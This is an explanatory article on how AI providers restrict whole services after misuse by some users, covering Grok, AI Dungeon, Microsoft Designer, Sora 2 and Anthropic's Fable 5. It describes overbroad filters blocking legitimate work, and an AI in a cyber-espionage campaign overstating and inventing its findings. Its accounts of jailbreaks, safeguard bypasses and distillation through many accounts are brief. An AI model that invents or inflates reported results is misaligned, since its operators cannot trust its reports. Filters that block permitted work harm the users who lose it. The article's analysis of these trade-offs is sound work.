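# Restricting an AI Service for Everyone After Misuse by a Few Users

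## What does it mean to restrict a whole AI service because of a few users?

When someone misuses a public AI model, the company that offers it can act against that person, usually by closing the account, or change the service so that nobody can do what the abuser did. When users try to produce sexual images of children, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acts against those users and leaves other accounts unchanged. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases, and bans them from its services.

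In January 2026, users were turning photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures with Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI that takes requests on his social media platform, X. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported that X then stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into bikinis and other revealing clothing. "This restriction applies to all users, including paid subscribers," the company wrote in a post reproduced by TechSpot. A swimwear shop with a consenting model would also have lost the function.

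X's measure was a service-wide restriction, which is a limit that a provider places on all users of a service, or on a whole class of them, whether or not they misused it. An account ban applies only to the account that the provider found misusing the service. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call something misuse only if a person sets out to do harm with AI. Harm that someone causes by accident or through incompetence doesn't count, and they concede that people disagree about which outcomes are harmful. Providers use the word more broadly. They also forbid copying their models through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which primarily harms the provider.

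### Why one change reaches everyone

X could do this with one change because Grok on X is a hosted model, which means that it runs on the provider's computers. Users reach a hosted model through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send it requests. Every request passes through machines that the provider controls, so a new rule on those machines applies to all users at once, without their having to install or agree to anything. Bans take more work because somebody has to find the account, review the evidence and watch for the owner's return. OpenAI acknowledges that some people it has banned try to come back under new accounts. A general rule is easier to impose, but it also stops users from doing some legitimate work, and the provider bears that loss only indirectly, when customers leave.

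None of this applies once a developer has published a model's weights, which the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* defines as the numerical parameters that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, which is called open-weight, and the developer can no longer control it. Anderljung and Hazell point out that people who have the weights can usually disable the safeguards, and that this was sometimes trivial with early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image model.

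*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) lists arrangements in between: gated access, API access and downloads with some components held back. It also warns against taking a provider's stated limits at face value. Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case. Somebody leaked the weights a week later, and Meta could not recall them through any rule on its servers.

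Open-weight models limit what restricting a hosted model can achieve. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The February 2026 edition found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

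### The four forms of restriction

Providers restrict hosted services in four main ways:

- They tighten filters, so that the service turns down requests it used to answer.
- They end free or anonymous use, so that only people who pay, or at least log in, can reach the model or one of its features.
- They demand identity verification, usually an official document and a live photograph.
- They exclude whole countries, or every company with controlling owners there.

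Anderljung and Hazell distinguish usage restrictions, which limit what people can do with a model, from user restrictions, which limit who can access it. Filters are usage restrictions, and the other forms are user restrictions. The user restrictions they have in mind are fairly narrow, such as checking customers against a list of known scammers. A service-wide user restriction requires a whole class of people to pay, prove something or stay away in order to stop misuse by a few of them.

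xAI applied more than one of these restrictions to Grok within a week. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that the company limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. Most users lost the feature, and the supposed benefit was that the company could more easily identify a subscriber with a credit card on file. The filter on revealing clothing followed on 14 January, along with a block on generating such pictures of real people where they are illegal. Although it resembles exclusion by country, the block is a filter that varies by location, since X did not bar people in those places from Grok.

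In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for any organisation that wanted access to certain future models. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* quotes the company's explanation that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies. OpenAI's current rules, in *API Organization Verification*, require anyone who has to verify to provide an original government-issued document and sometimes a selfie, and allow each person to verify only one account or organisation.

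Exclusion by ownership is the bluntest of the four, because individual users can't lift it by anything they do or prove. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already barred use from China and some other places. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it extended the bar to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those places.

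Some measures fall between restricting everyone and sanctioning individuals. In June 2026 Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could ask users for a passport or driving licence and a selfie. A spokesman said the company would ask only a small subset of users, whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, as part of an appeals process, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). That is closer to an individual sanction than to a service-wide restriction, though a flag is only a suspicion and may be wrong.

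### How a filter works and how it errs

Anthropic's filters use safety classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that check requests or outputs and block those that score as harmful. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers run on every request users send to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. They also check whatever else the model reads, including files and web search results, so a user can trigger the filter with text that someone else wrote.

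When a classifier blocks a request, the provider can refuse to answer or send the request to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Anthropic labels fallback answers as coming from that other model. It uses fallbacks for higher-risk cybersecurity requests, for example, but gives no answer to attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. A model can also decline a request on its own, without a classifier. Anthropic's billing guide for developers distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks, though the developer's software receives both under the same label.

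Classifiers make two kinds of errors. A false positive is a legitimate request or user that the system treats as misuse. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which responded with a content-policy warning to a prompt for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A false negative is misuse that the system lets through. Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin of requests that the company blocks even though they are very likely harmless, so that fewer harmful requests get through.

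The number of innocent people a filter stops for each abuser depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of requests that are misuse or of users who are abusers. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are misuse, and that a filter catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It also blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests is misuse. The figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to any filter for a rare event.

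The base rate of misuse is not always low. Nolan reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, tracked the Grok account's pictures on X for 24 hours and classed 85 per cent of them as sexualised, at roughly 6,700 an hour. According to Kapoor, AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, examined more than 20,000 Grok images and found people in "minimal attire" in over half. The two counts used different categories, and both counted pictures rather than people, so a modest number of busy accounts could have produced them. Even so, "a few users" is a doubtful description of what was happening on Grok that month.

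### Restrictions after misuse and ahead of it

X's restriction was reactive, meaning it followed misuse that others had already documented. Researchers had counted the pictures, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, had announced an investigation. A restriction is anticipatory when a provider expects such misuse and acts before anyone has documented it on its service.

Anthropic restricted biology queries to its model Claude Fable 5 in anticipation of misuse. It blocked almost all of them at launch because its own assessments indicated that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. A person who asked what a lab result meant could get an answer from a weaker model. In an August 2026 post, the company wrote that it had known the classifier would produce many false positives and had accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also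 reported that biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model had dropped by about 85 per cent in its testing after it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

After a reactive restriction, outsiders can at least try to compare misuse before and after. With an anticipatory one, there is no earlier misuse to compare against, and outsiders can't distinguish a filter that prevented a catastrophe from one that prevented nothing. The 85 per cent figure is a good measure of how broad the first filter was, but it doesn't show how many weapon-makers either version stopped.

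The Grok and Fable 5 restrictions also differ in what users lost. People who had been editing pictures with Grok lost a feature they already had, while biologists had never had access to Fable 5. Anthropic argues that the realistic alternative to a very broad filter was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on whether a narrower filter was really infeasible at launch, and the evidence for that is mostly Anthropic's own statement that tuning one takes time.

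Many real cases mix the two. When Anthropic extended its regional ban to foreign-owned companies, it said it had observed firms from restricted regions reaching its services through subsidiaries elsewhere. But the harms it named were largely ones it feared, namely that such firms could build applications for adversaries' militaries and intelligence services or distil its models. OpenAI similarly cited past violations as the reason for its identity checks, which controlled access to future models.

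### Why this is a spillover

In economics, a spillover, or externality, occurs when one person's conduct affects someone who has no dealings with them. A service-wide restriction creates a spillover because the provider responds to one user's misuse by changing the rule for everyone, including users who have never interacted with the abuser.

A restriction can affect users who had no part in the misuse that led to it. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* traces the controls to a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep out foreign nationals, both inside the United States and abroad. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality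 in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter against the requests at issue. Programmers with no connection to the jailbreak had lost the model for more than two weeks, and The Decoder notes that the new filter also blocks harmless programming tasks more often.

Measures aimed at a few users can also cost other customers money. Anthropic charges for certain requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output, including those blocked by its biology classifier. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A customer whose innocent question is blocked in one of these categories therefore pays because of what the attackers do. Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where its false positive rates were lowest as of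 September 2026, which reduces the number of customers charged this way but doesn't eliminate them.

Restrictions can also benefit people who had no part in the misuse. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in filtering it, which would make email less useful to everyone. They also describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which nearly every attempt to stop bad uses hinders good ones too. The gains and losses often fall on different people. The women whose photographs Grok users altered did not need to use Grok to benefit from a tighter filter, while the customers who lost a function may never have misused it.

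## What did companies do after the abuse of AI Dungeon, Microsoft Designer and Sora?

Almost five years before xAI restricted Grok, Latitude, a small games company in Utah, had to stop some of its players from creating sexual stories about children. Its game, AI Dungeon, is a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude rented the model from OpenAI, so OpenAI could shut the game down by withdrawing access to the model.

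### AI Dungeon, April 2021

According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most customers of GPT-3, its leading text generator at the time, to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but Latitude didn't have to use them. OpenAI then found through a new monitoring system that some players were typing words that led the game to produce sexual scenes involving children, and it told Latitude to act immediately.

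Latitude gives a different order of events in *OpenAI and Filters*, AI Dungeon's later apology to players. The company writes that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it approached OpenAI. Neither company said how many players were involved.

Latitude's staff had already been banning players they caught misusing the game. OpenAI now wanted the game itself to change, and by Latitude's account it offered two options. Latitude could adopt OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked adult sex and fantasy violence, or build its own very quickly. Latitude built its own filter and launched it on 26 April without telling players, according to Utah Business. Players found out when the game started responding to some of their stories with an error message. Latitude explained the filter in a blog post the next day.

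The filter's stated target was sexual content involving minors, but it blocked much more. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop". In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said that she had been playing a mother and the game blocked her from hugging her children goodbye before work. The filter also flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, just after the player had used a swear word. Some users posted screenshots of material that the filter should have blocked but didn't.

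The false positives irritated players, but the human review made them angrier. Latitude said that its staff would check flagged stories, including private ones, and that if a flag was correct they might look through that user's other stories. Many players had written things they never meant anyone to see. Wired reported that a player who had found a security flaw in the game analysed 188,000 adventures and found sexually explicit words in 31 per cent of them. Another player told Vice that the game had helped with the aftermath of childhood sexual abuse, and that the new moderation felt like discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom.

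Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, replied that staff looked at stories only in very few cases. In AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, Latitude says it learned a month later, on 27 May, that somebody had posted about 100 clippings from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. OpenAI traced the leak to a contractor who was labelling text to help it identify sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had passed on the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. Latitude's own moderators had not leaked the stories, but the effort to detect abuse had exposed players' private writing to a stranger.

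AI Dungeon's rating on Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6 within about three weeks of the change, according to Utah Business. Players were deliberately driving the score down, so it reflects their anger but is weak evidence of how many left. Some moved to NovelAI, a new rival built on an open model.

Players were not always to blame for the content. Members of the game's community found unsafe text in the data that Latitude had used to adapt OpenAI's model to the game, and told the company. Latitude removed the text and trained a new version, then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had the same problem. The game could therefore write forbidden scenes that players had not asked for, and because the first filter banned accounts automatically, some players lost their accounts over passages the model had written. Latitude has an interest in sharing the blame with OpenAI,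 its former supplier, but Wired also reported that players had noticed the game writing children into sexual scenes in its first months, well before Latitude had any reason to defend itself.

Latitude loosened its moderation system in August 2021. It ended human review of private stories and agreed with OpenAI that requests that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to one of Latitude's own models. Anthropic later used a similar fallback for Fable 5. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* notes that the affected players got slower responses but could keep playing. According to the current AI Dungeon guidebook, Latitude no longer moderates unpublished single-player stories and restricts only what the model may write. The game drafts several replies to each input, so if one fails the filter, the player can receive another.

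### Microsoft Designer, January 2024

Microsoft Designer was a free image generator built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. On Wednesday 24 January 2024, sexually explicit fakes of the singer Taylor Swift began to spread widely on X, and people soon suspected that they had been made with Designer.

News outlets published very different figures for the size of the audience:

- NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* put it at more than 27 million views in 19 hours, for images that one account had posted before X suspended it.
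- The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024) counted more than 45 million views of a single post, which stayed up for about 17 hours.
- The Star's *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024) gave 47 million views for one image.

These view counts may come from the same post at different times, so adding them together could count the same views twice. They leave out views of copies that other accounts posted, and they can count one person more than once. They also don't measure how many people had used Designer to make such pictures, which is the figure needed to judge what Microsoft did next.

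The technology news site 404 Media linked the images to Designer. Its first report, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, said that its journalists had seen the same images in a Telegram group a day before they flooded X, and that the group used a free Microsoft image generator. Its follow-up, *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, also named 4chan as a source. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced the images to 4chan too. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that Graphika found users there had made a game of producing lewd pictures of famous women, and that one thread urged people to try to defeat the safeguards on Designer and other generators.

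That is good evidence that people were trying to abuse Designer, but it does not establish that Designer produced the images of Swift. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024) noted that other outlets had repeated the Telegram story without confirming it, and that it could find nobody on 4chan claiming responsibility. Graphika's thread partly answers the doubt about 4chan. NBC New York reported a further complication, which is that the images carried a watermark from an older website known for fake nudes of celebrities.

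Microsoft restricted what every Designer user could ask for before it had established that Designer was the cause. The company said it had been unable to reproduce the images with its tools. Its filters for explicit content had been running, and "we have found no evidence that they were bypassed so far," according to the statement in Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*. It had still strengthened its filtering of text prompts "out of an abundance of caution".

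404 Media then checked the loopholes it had reported and found that they no longer worked, which suggests that Designer had been letting through requests it should have refused. VentureBeat went further and wrote that some users had clearly got round the safeguards. Microsoft's statement that it had seen no bypass may still be compatible with these reports, since a filter can run as designed and still produce a false negative, passing a picture it should stop.

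Microsoft's decision to act early was defensible, because the images were still spreading and the gap that 404 Media described needed closing whether or not it had been used to make these particular pictures. But Microsoft described the change only in general terms, so users whose harmless prompts now failed could not tell whether the new filter was responsible. Nor can anyone outside the company estimate how much legitimate work the filter stopped. VentureBeat reported that Neil Turkewitz, a former recording industry executive, criticised the change, arguing that it was designed to protect celebrities and might leave less famous people exposed.

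Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, thought the company should have acted much sooner. He reported a weakness in DALL-E 3 to his managers on 1 December 2023, nearly eight weeks before the Swift images spread. According to GeekWire, he also reported it to OpenAI, heard nothing, and on 14 December published a letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the model. He says Microsoft's lawyers had him delete it. Both companies replied that they had investigated and that his technique did not get past their safety systems. Jones called the Swift images an example of the kind of abuse he had worried about, but never claimed that his technique had produced them.

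### X's search block and Microsoft's blocked phrases

X took a blunter approach than Microsoft by blocking searches for Swift's name. By Sunday 28 January, a search returned only an error message and a suggestion to try again. Joe Benarroch, X's head of business operations, said the block was temporary. Rappler reported that X lifted it on Monday evening. However, the search "Taylor Swift AI" still seemed to fail on Tuesday, according to Associated Press' *X restores Taylor Swift searches after deepfake explicit images triggered temporary block* (2024).

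The block was unlikely to do much good, because it came days after X had removed the most widely seen post and users found an easy way around it. It also hampered Swift's fans, who had been flooding X with ordinary pictures of her to bury the fakes, since anyone who got the error message could not find those pictures either.

Microsoft added more restrictions in March, but this time user misuse was only part of the problem. On 6 March Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about Copilot Designer, another name under which Microsoft offered DALL-E 3 image generation. He complained that the tool added harmful content to innocent requests, according to *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024). For example, the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman.

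By 8 March Microsoft had blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Jones had found that prompts about abortion could produce violent images. Blocking the phrases stopped those images, but it also prevented campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate from using the tool to illustrate their position. Stuff (2024) tried the prompts and got a message that something might have triggered Microsoft's "Responsible AI guidelines". IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* (2024) reported that Microsoft had also begun warning users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Users could now be suspected of misuse for typing an ordinary political phrase, because of the images the model tended to produce.

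The phrase list also left some problems in place. The Decoder noted that the tool still produced violent car crash scenes and images of Disney characters. Jones told the Associated Press that safeguards in ChatGPT, which used the same image model, already dealt with many of the faults. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed the images without blocking the subjects.

### Sora 2, October 2025

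OpenAI's Sora 2 lets users make realistic videos from a written description. Michigan Public (2025) reported that within three weeks of its launch, people were circulating fake clips of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes. His daughter, Bernice King, objected to users presenting him in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, according to Gutierrez (2025). King's estate asked OpenAI to intervene.

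Late on 16 October, OpenAI and the estate announced that Sora would stop making videos of King while the company strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* stresses that OpenAI acted only after the estate's request. The company attributed the problem to "some users", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). The pause applied to everyone, including people who had not made racist clips, such as a teacher who wanted to show a class King speaking in Washington.

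Sora's users had less clearly broken a rule than those of AI Dungeon or Designer. Sora had permitted videos of historical figures, and several families criticised OpenAI for allowing the offensive ones, rather than for failing to enforce a ban. Some of the clips were plainly racist, but "disrespectful", the word OpenAI and the estate used, could also describe satire or an unflattering drama, and reasonable people disagree about whether a family should be able to stop those. In a statement quoted by CP24 (2025), OpenAI recognised "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but concluded that public figures and their families should have the final say.

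Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) reported that, in the same statement, OpenAI also let representatives and estates of other historical figures ask it to keep a likeness out of Sora. This opt-out falls short of the principle OpenAI had just announced. If families should control a likeness, one would expect the company to ask them first. Under an opt-out, users can go on depicting a person until a representative finds out and objects, and a historical figure with no organised estate may have nobody to do so. The opt-out also blocks every depiction of the person, whether it is a historian's reconstruction or an insult.

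The pause on making new videos of King could not remove the ones people had already made. Bloomberg found a fake clip of King swearing during his most famous speech posted directly beneath OpenAI's announcement. Its maker may have created it before the pause, so the clip does not show that the block failed.

### How quickly the companies acted, and how broadly

All three companies moved fast once someone with power over them or their reputation complained. Microsoft changed Designer within days of the Swift images going viral, and OpenAI paused depictions of King in the third week after Sora 2's launch. The responses look slower when measured from the first warnings. Walton had acknowledged players' discomfort with AI Dungeon's sexual content within days of its launch in December 2019, about sixteen months before the April 2021 filter. Before the Swift images spread, Jones had spent much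 of December trying to get someone to act on DALL-E 3.

Acting in a hurry can also harm users, as it did in AI Dungeon's case. Latitude calls its filter "rushed" and attributes the many false positives to the short time it had. That explanation is convenient for Latitude, because OpenAI set the deadline. Still, the filter's mistakes were so basic that a few days of testing on ordinary stories would probably have revealed many of them.

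A rule's wording did not reliably show how much it would block in practice. Latitude prohibited one kind of content that almost nobody defends, but enforcing the ban meant judging what a story was about, and the software did that badly. OpenAI's pause on depictions of King was easier to apply because it depended only on one person's identity. People could understand exactly what they had lost, although the pause did not separate good uses from bad. Microsoft's March list was also simple to enforce, but it blocked subjects to deal with a fault in the model.

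Of the three companies, OpenAI gave the clearest notice. Its public statement named the person concerned and gave the reason. Latitude admitted that it had surprised players by testing its filter without announcing it. Microsoft spoke to reporters about Designer, but the message it showed blocked users of Copilot Designer did not identify the rule they had broken. Without that information, users can't easily rephrase an innocent request or argue that the provider has made a mistake.

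X dropped its search block within days, and Latitude eventually restored most of its players' freedom. Microsoft and OpenAI set no end date when they announced their restrictions, although OpenAI called its measure a pause. Latitude had strong reasons to relent, because subscribers were threatening to cancel and its own models could handle the blocked requests. Its players could also point to specific sentences that the filter had got wrong. Designer's users had a much harder time identifying such errors, because Microsoft had never told them what the new filter was supposed to block.

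## Why is banning the abusers not enough?

Latitude's staff were already banning players who misused AI Dungeon when OpenAI told the company to change the game itself. A ban doesn't affect other users, but it works only if the provider identifies the right account, acts before its owner has done much harm, and can stop that person from coming back.

### How a provider finds misuse

Providers find misuse through automated systems, their own investigators and outside reports. Automated detection is simplest when the forbidden material is already known. Anthropic compares the images users upload with known images of child sexual abuse, a technique called hash matching, and runs a classifier to look for new ones. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), hash matching produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports the company sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children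 in the first half of 2026, and the classifier produced 2,018.

A fraud or a break-in has no such fingerprint, so people have to interpret what they see. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators review the suspicious activity, establish who is behind it if the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then use what they learned to improve the company's classifiers and policies. An investigation of one abuser can therefore lead to a stricter filter for everyone, even if the public never hears of the case.

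Outside reports matter because a provider sees only what happens on its own service, and scam victims usually encounter the scam elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp started an investigation of a Cambodian scam ring. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats user reports as a second channel alongside the company's own detection.

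After an automated system flags an account, someone has to decide how to respond. In June 2025, OpenAI's system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether the owner had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to a Canadian minister (O’Leary, 2026). In February 2026, the owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

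### What a ban achieves

A ban cuts off one account's access to the model. It interrupts whatever the owner was doing, and they may have to spend money and time to start again. They still have any text, code or pictures the model already gave them.

In theory, a provider could go further and sue, because its users have agreed to terms that forbid misuse. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers and counts 127 distinct restrictions, but finds that developers rarely disclose how they enforce them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) doubts that many of these terms would hold up in court. When it was written, no developer had sought damages or a court order against someone for breaking them, although the largest companies could afford to.

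They think the main obstacle is the law. Developers probably have no copyright in what their models produce, and some courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright doesn't protect. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it does not cover someone who gets a model's output second-hand. If they are right, an abuser who breaks the terms without committing a crime risks little more than losing the account.

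### Where bans fail

Banned users, including organised groups, can come back. The Tumbler Ridge killer had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered this account only after the killer's name became public. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports "recidivism" by an influence operation, probably from Russia. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to its models. The operator was back within days, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

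Banned users can return most easily when accounts are free. For example, people opened throwaway accounts to use the free trial of Midjourney, an image generator. Identity checks can make returning harder, but only if the user can't borrow or fake an identity.

Even a permanent ban may come too late. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) described a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, run through a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. OpenAI thought the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, based on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, but could not verify this. No ban would have returned the victims' money. Anthropic found a similar problem in April 2026, when a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users.

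The dating apps were hard to catch because their instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Nobody could tell from a single conversation that the user believed they were talking to a human. Henderson and Lemley give a simpler example, a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one.

Even a full record of scientific work may not show what the work is for. Anthropic investigated a researcher who had used Claude to catalogue venom toxins and design new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the same catalogue could help someone design a paralysing agent. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through because it was designed to target known weapons rather than new compounds. The company eventually banned the account for getting round its regional restrictions, without having established that the researcher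 meant any harm.

Abusers can also spread one job over so many accounts that none stands out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic says that in a later case one of the three, Moonshot, passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, no more than an ordinary person might send. Some accounts were surely much busier than others, but a limit on each account's use would have missed many of the accounts.

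Banning abusive accounts one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, the traffic moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can act against all of them together. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but any provider would face the same difficulty.

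Several people may also use the same account, so banning it can harm people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic investigated one account that belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and a ban would cut off all of them. In another case, criminals spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an API key (a password that lets software use the model) stolen from a legitimate customer. Closing that customer's account would stop the attackers but also punish one of their victims.

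### How many abusers are there?

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it banned. Its *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million for the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025. In January 2026, Anthropic reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it reports 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many.

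None of these reports gives the total number of accounts, so readers can't calculate what share of Claude's users Anthropic banned. The jump in bans in 2026 is also not good evidence that abuse grew eightfold. Anthropic counts bans for breaking its regional rules together with bans for crime, so the total could include both a hacker and a student in Shanghai who wanted help with an essay. Fraudulent accounts opened by the thousand inflate the total further, but it leaves out abusers Anthropic did not catch.

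Some bans appear to have been mistakes. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11 per cent of the number of appeals. In the second half of 2024 the figure was about 4 per cent. These percentages do not show what share of all bans were mistaken, because innocent users may not appeal and someone with a hundred fake accounts has little reason to.

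Counts of serious abuse are much smaller, but they are incomplete. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques, so the count leaves out those with too little detail.

OpenAI mostly reports how many operations it has disrupted, not how many accounts it has banned. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its February 2026 report describes bans of "a cluster" or "a small set" of accounts, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two more clusters but doesn't give the number of accounts in either. O'Leary's letter refers to "hundreds of millions of users", so OpenAI gives a rough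 total of users but no count of abusive accounts to compare with it.

Anthropic notes that Google has also published a tracker of distillation attacks, but distillation is only one kind of misuse. OpenAI blamed "a small minority of developers" for its identity checks. It may well have been right, but its threat reports do not include the numbers needed to verify the claim.

### One group, about thirty targets

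Even an accurate percentage would not show how much the abusers matter, because a single group can do serious damage. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected people using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computer systems. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

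The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, which let a few human operators pursue many targets at once. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans could not recover the data the group had already stolen. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing systems to detect such attacks earlier. The improved classifiers also applied to security professionals testing their own employers' networks. Anthropic did not report how many of these professionals' requests it blocked.

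Anthropic also did not name the victims or publish the number of accounts involved, and outsiders can't easily verify its findings. The case is good evidence that one determined group can cause harm far out of proportion to its share of users, but it doesn't show how few accounts that takes.

### Pressure from outside

A provider that has banned an abuser may still face pressure to do more. Journalists can create that pressure by showing that anyone can use a loophole, as 404 Media did with Microsoft Designer. Banning the people who had already used that loophole would not have stopped others from using it.

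Governments can demand changes as well. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later. OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for going to the police, and she wrote that under the new criteria it would report the account it had banned in June. She also promised direct contacts for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized, but British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

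These promises removed no features from ChatGPT, but some of them could affect people who have never threatened anyone. If OpenAI lowers a threshold, its staff will read more innocent conversations, and the company may report some of them to the police. The political incentive still favours a lower threshold, because missing a killer is much more likely to cause a national scandal than wrongly flagging a novelist.

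Lawsuits, payment companies and app stores can put the same kind of pressure on a provider. A court can make it pay for harm, a card company can cut off its income, and an app store can block its access to customers. Any of them can threaten the whole service because of what a few users do, as OpenAI could with AI Dungeon.

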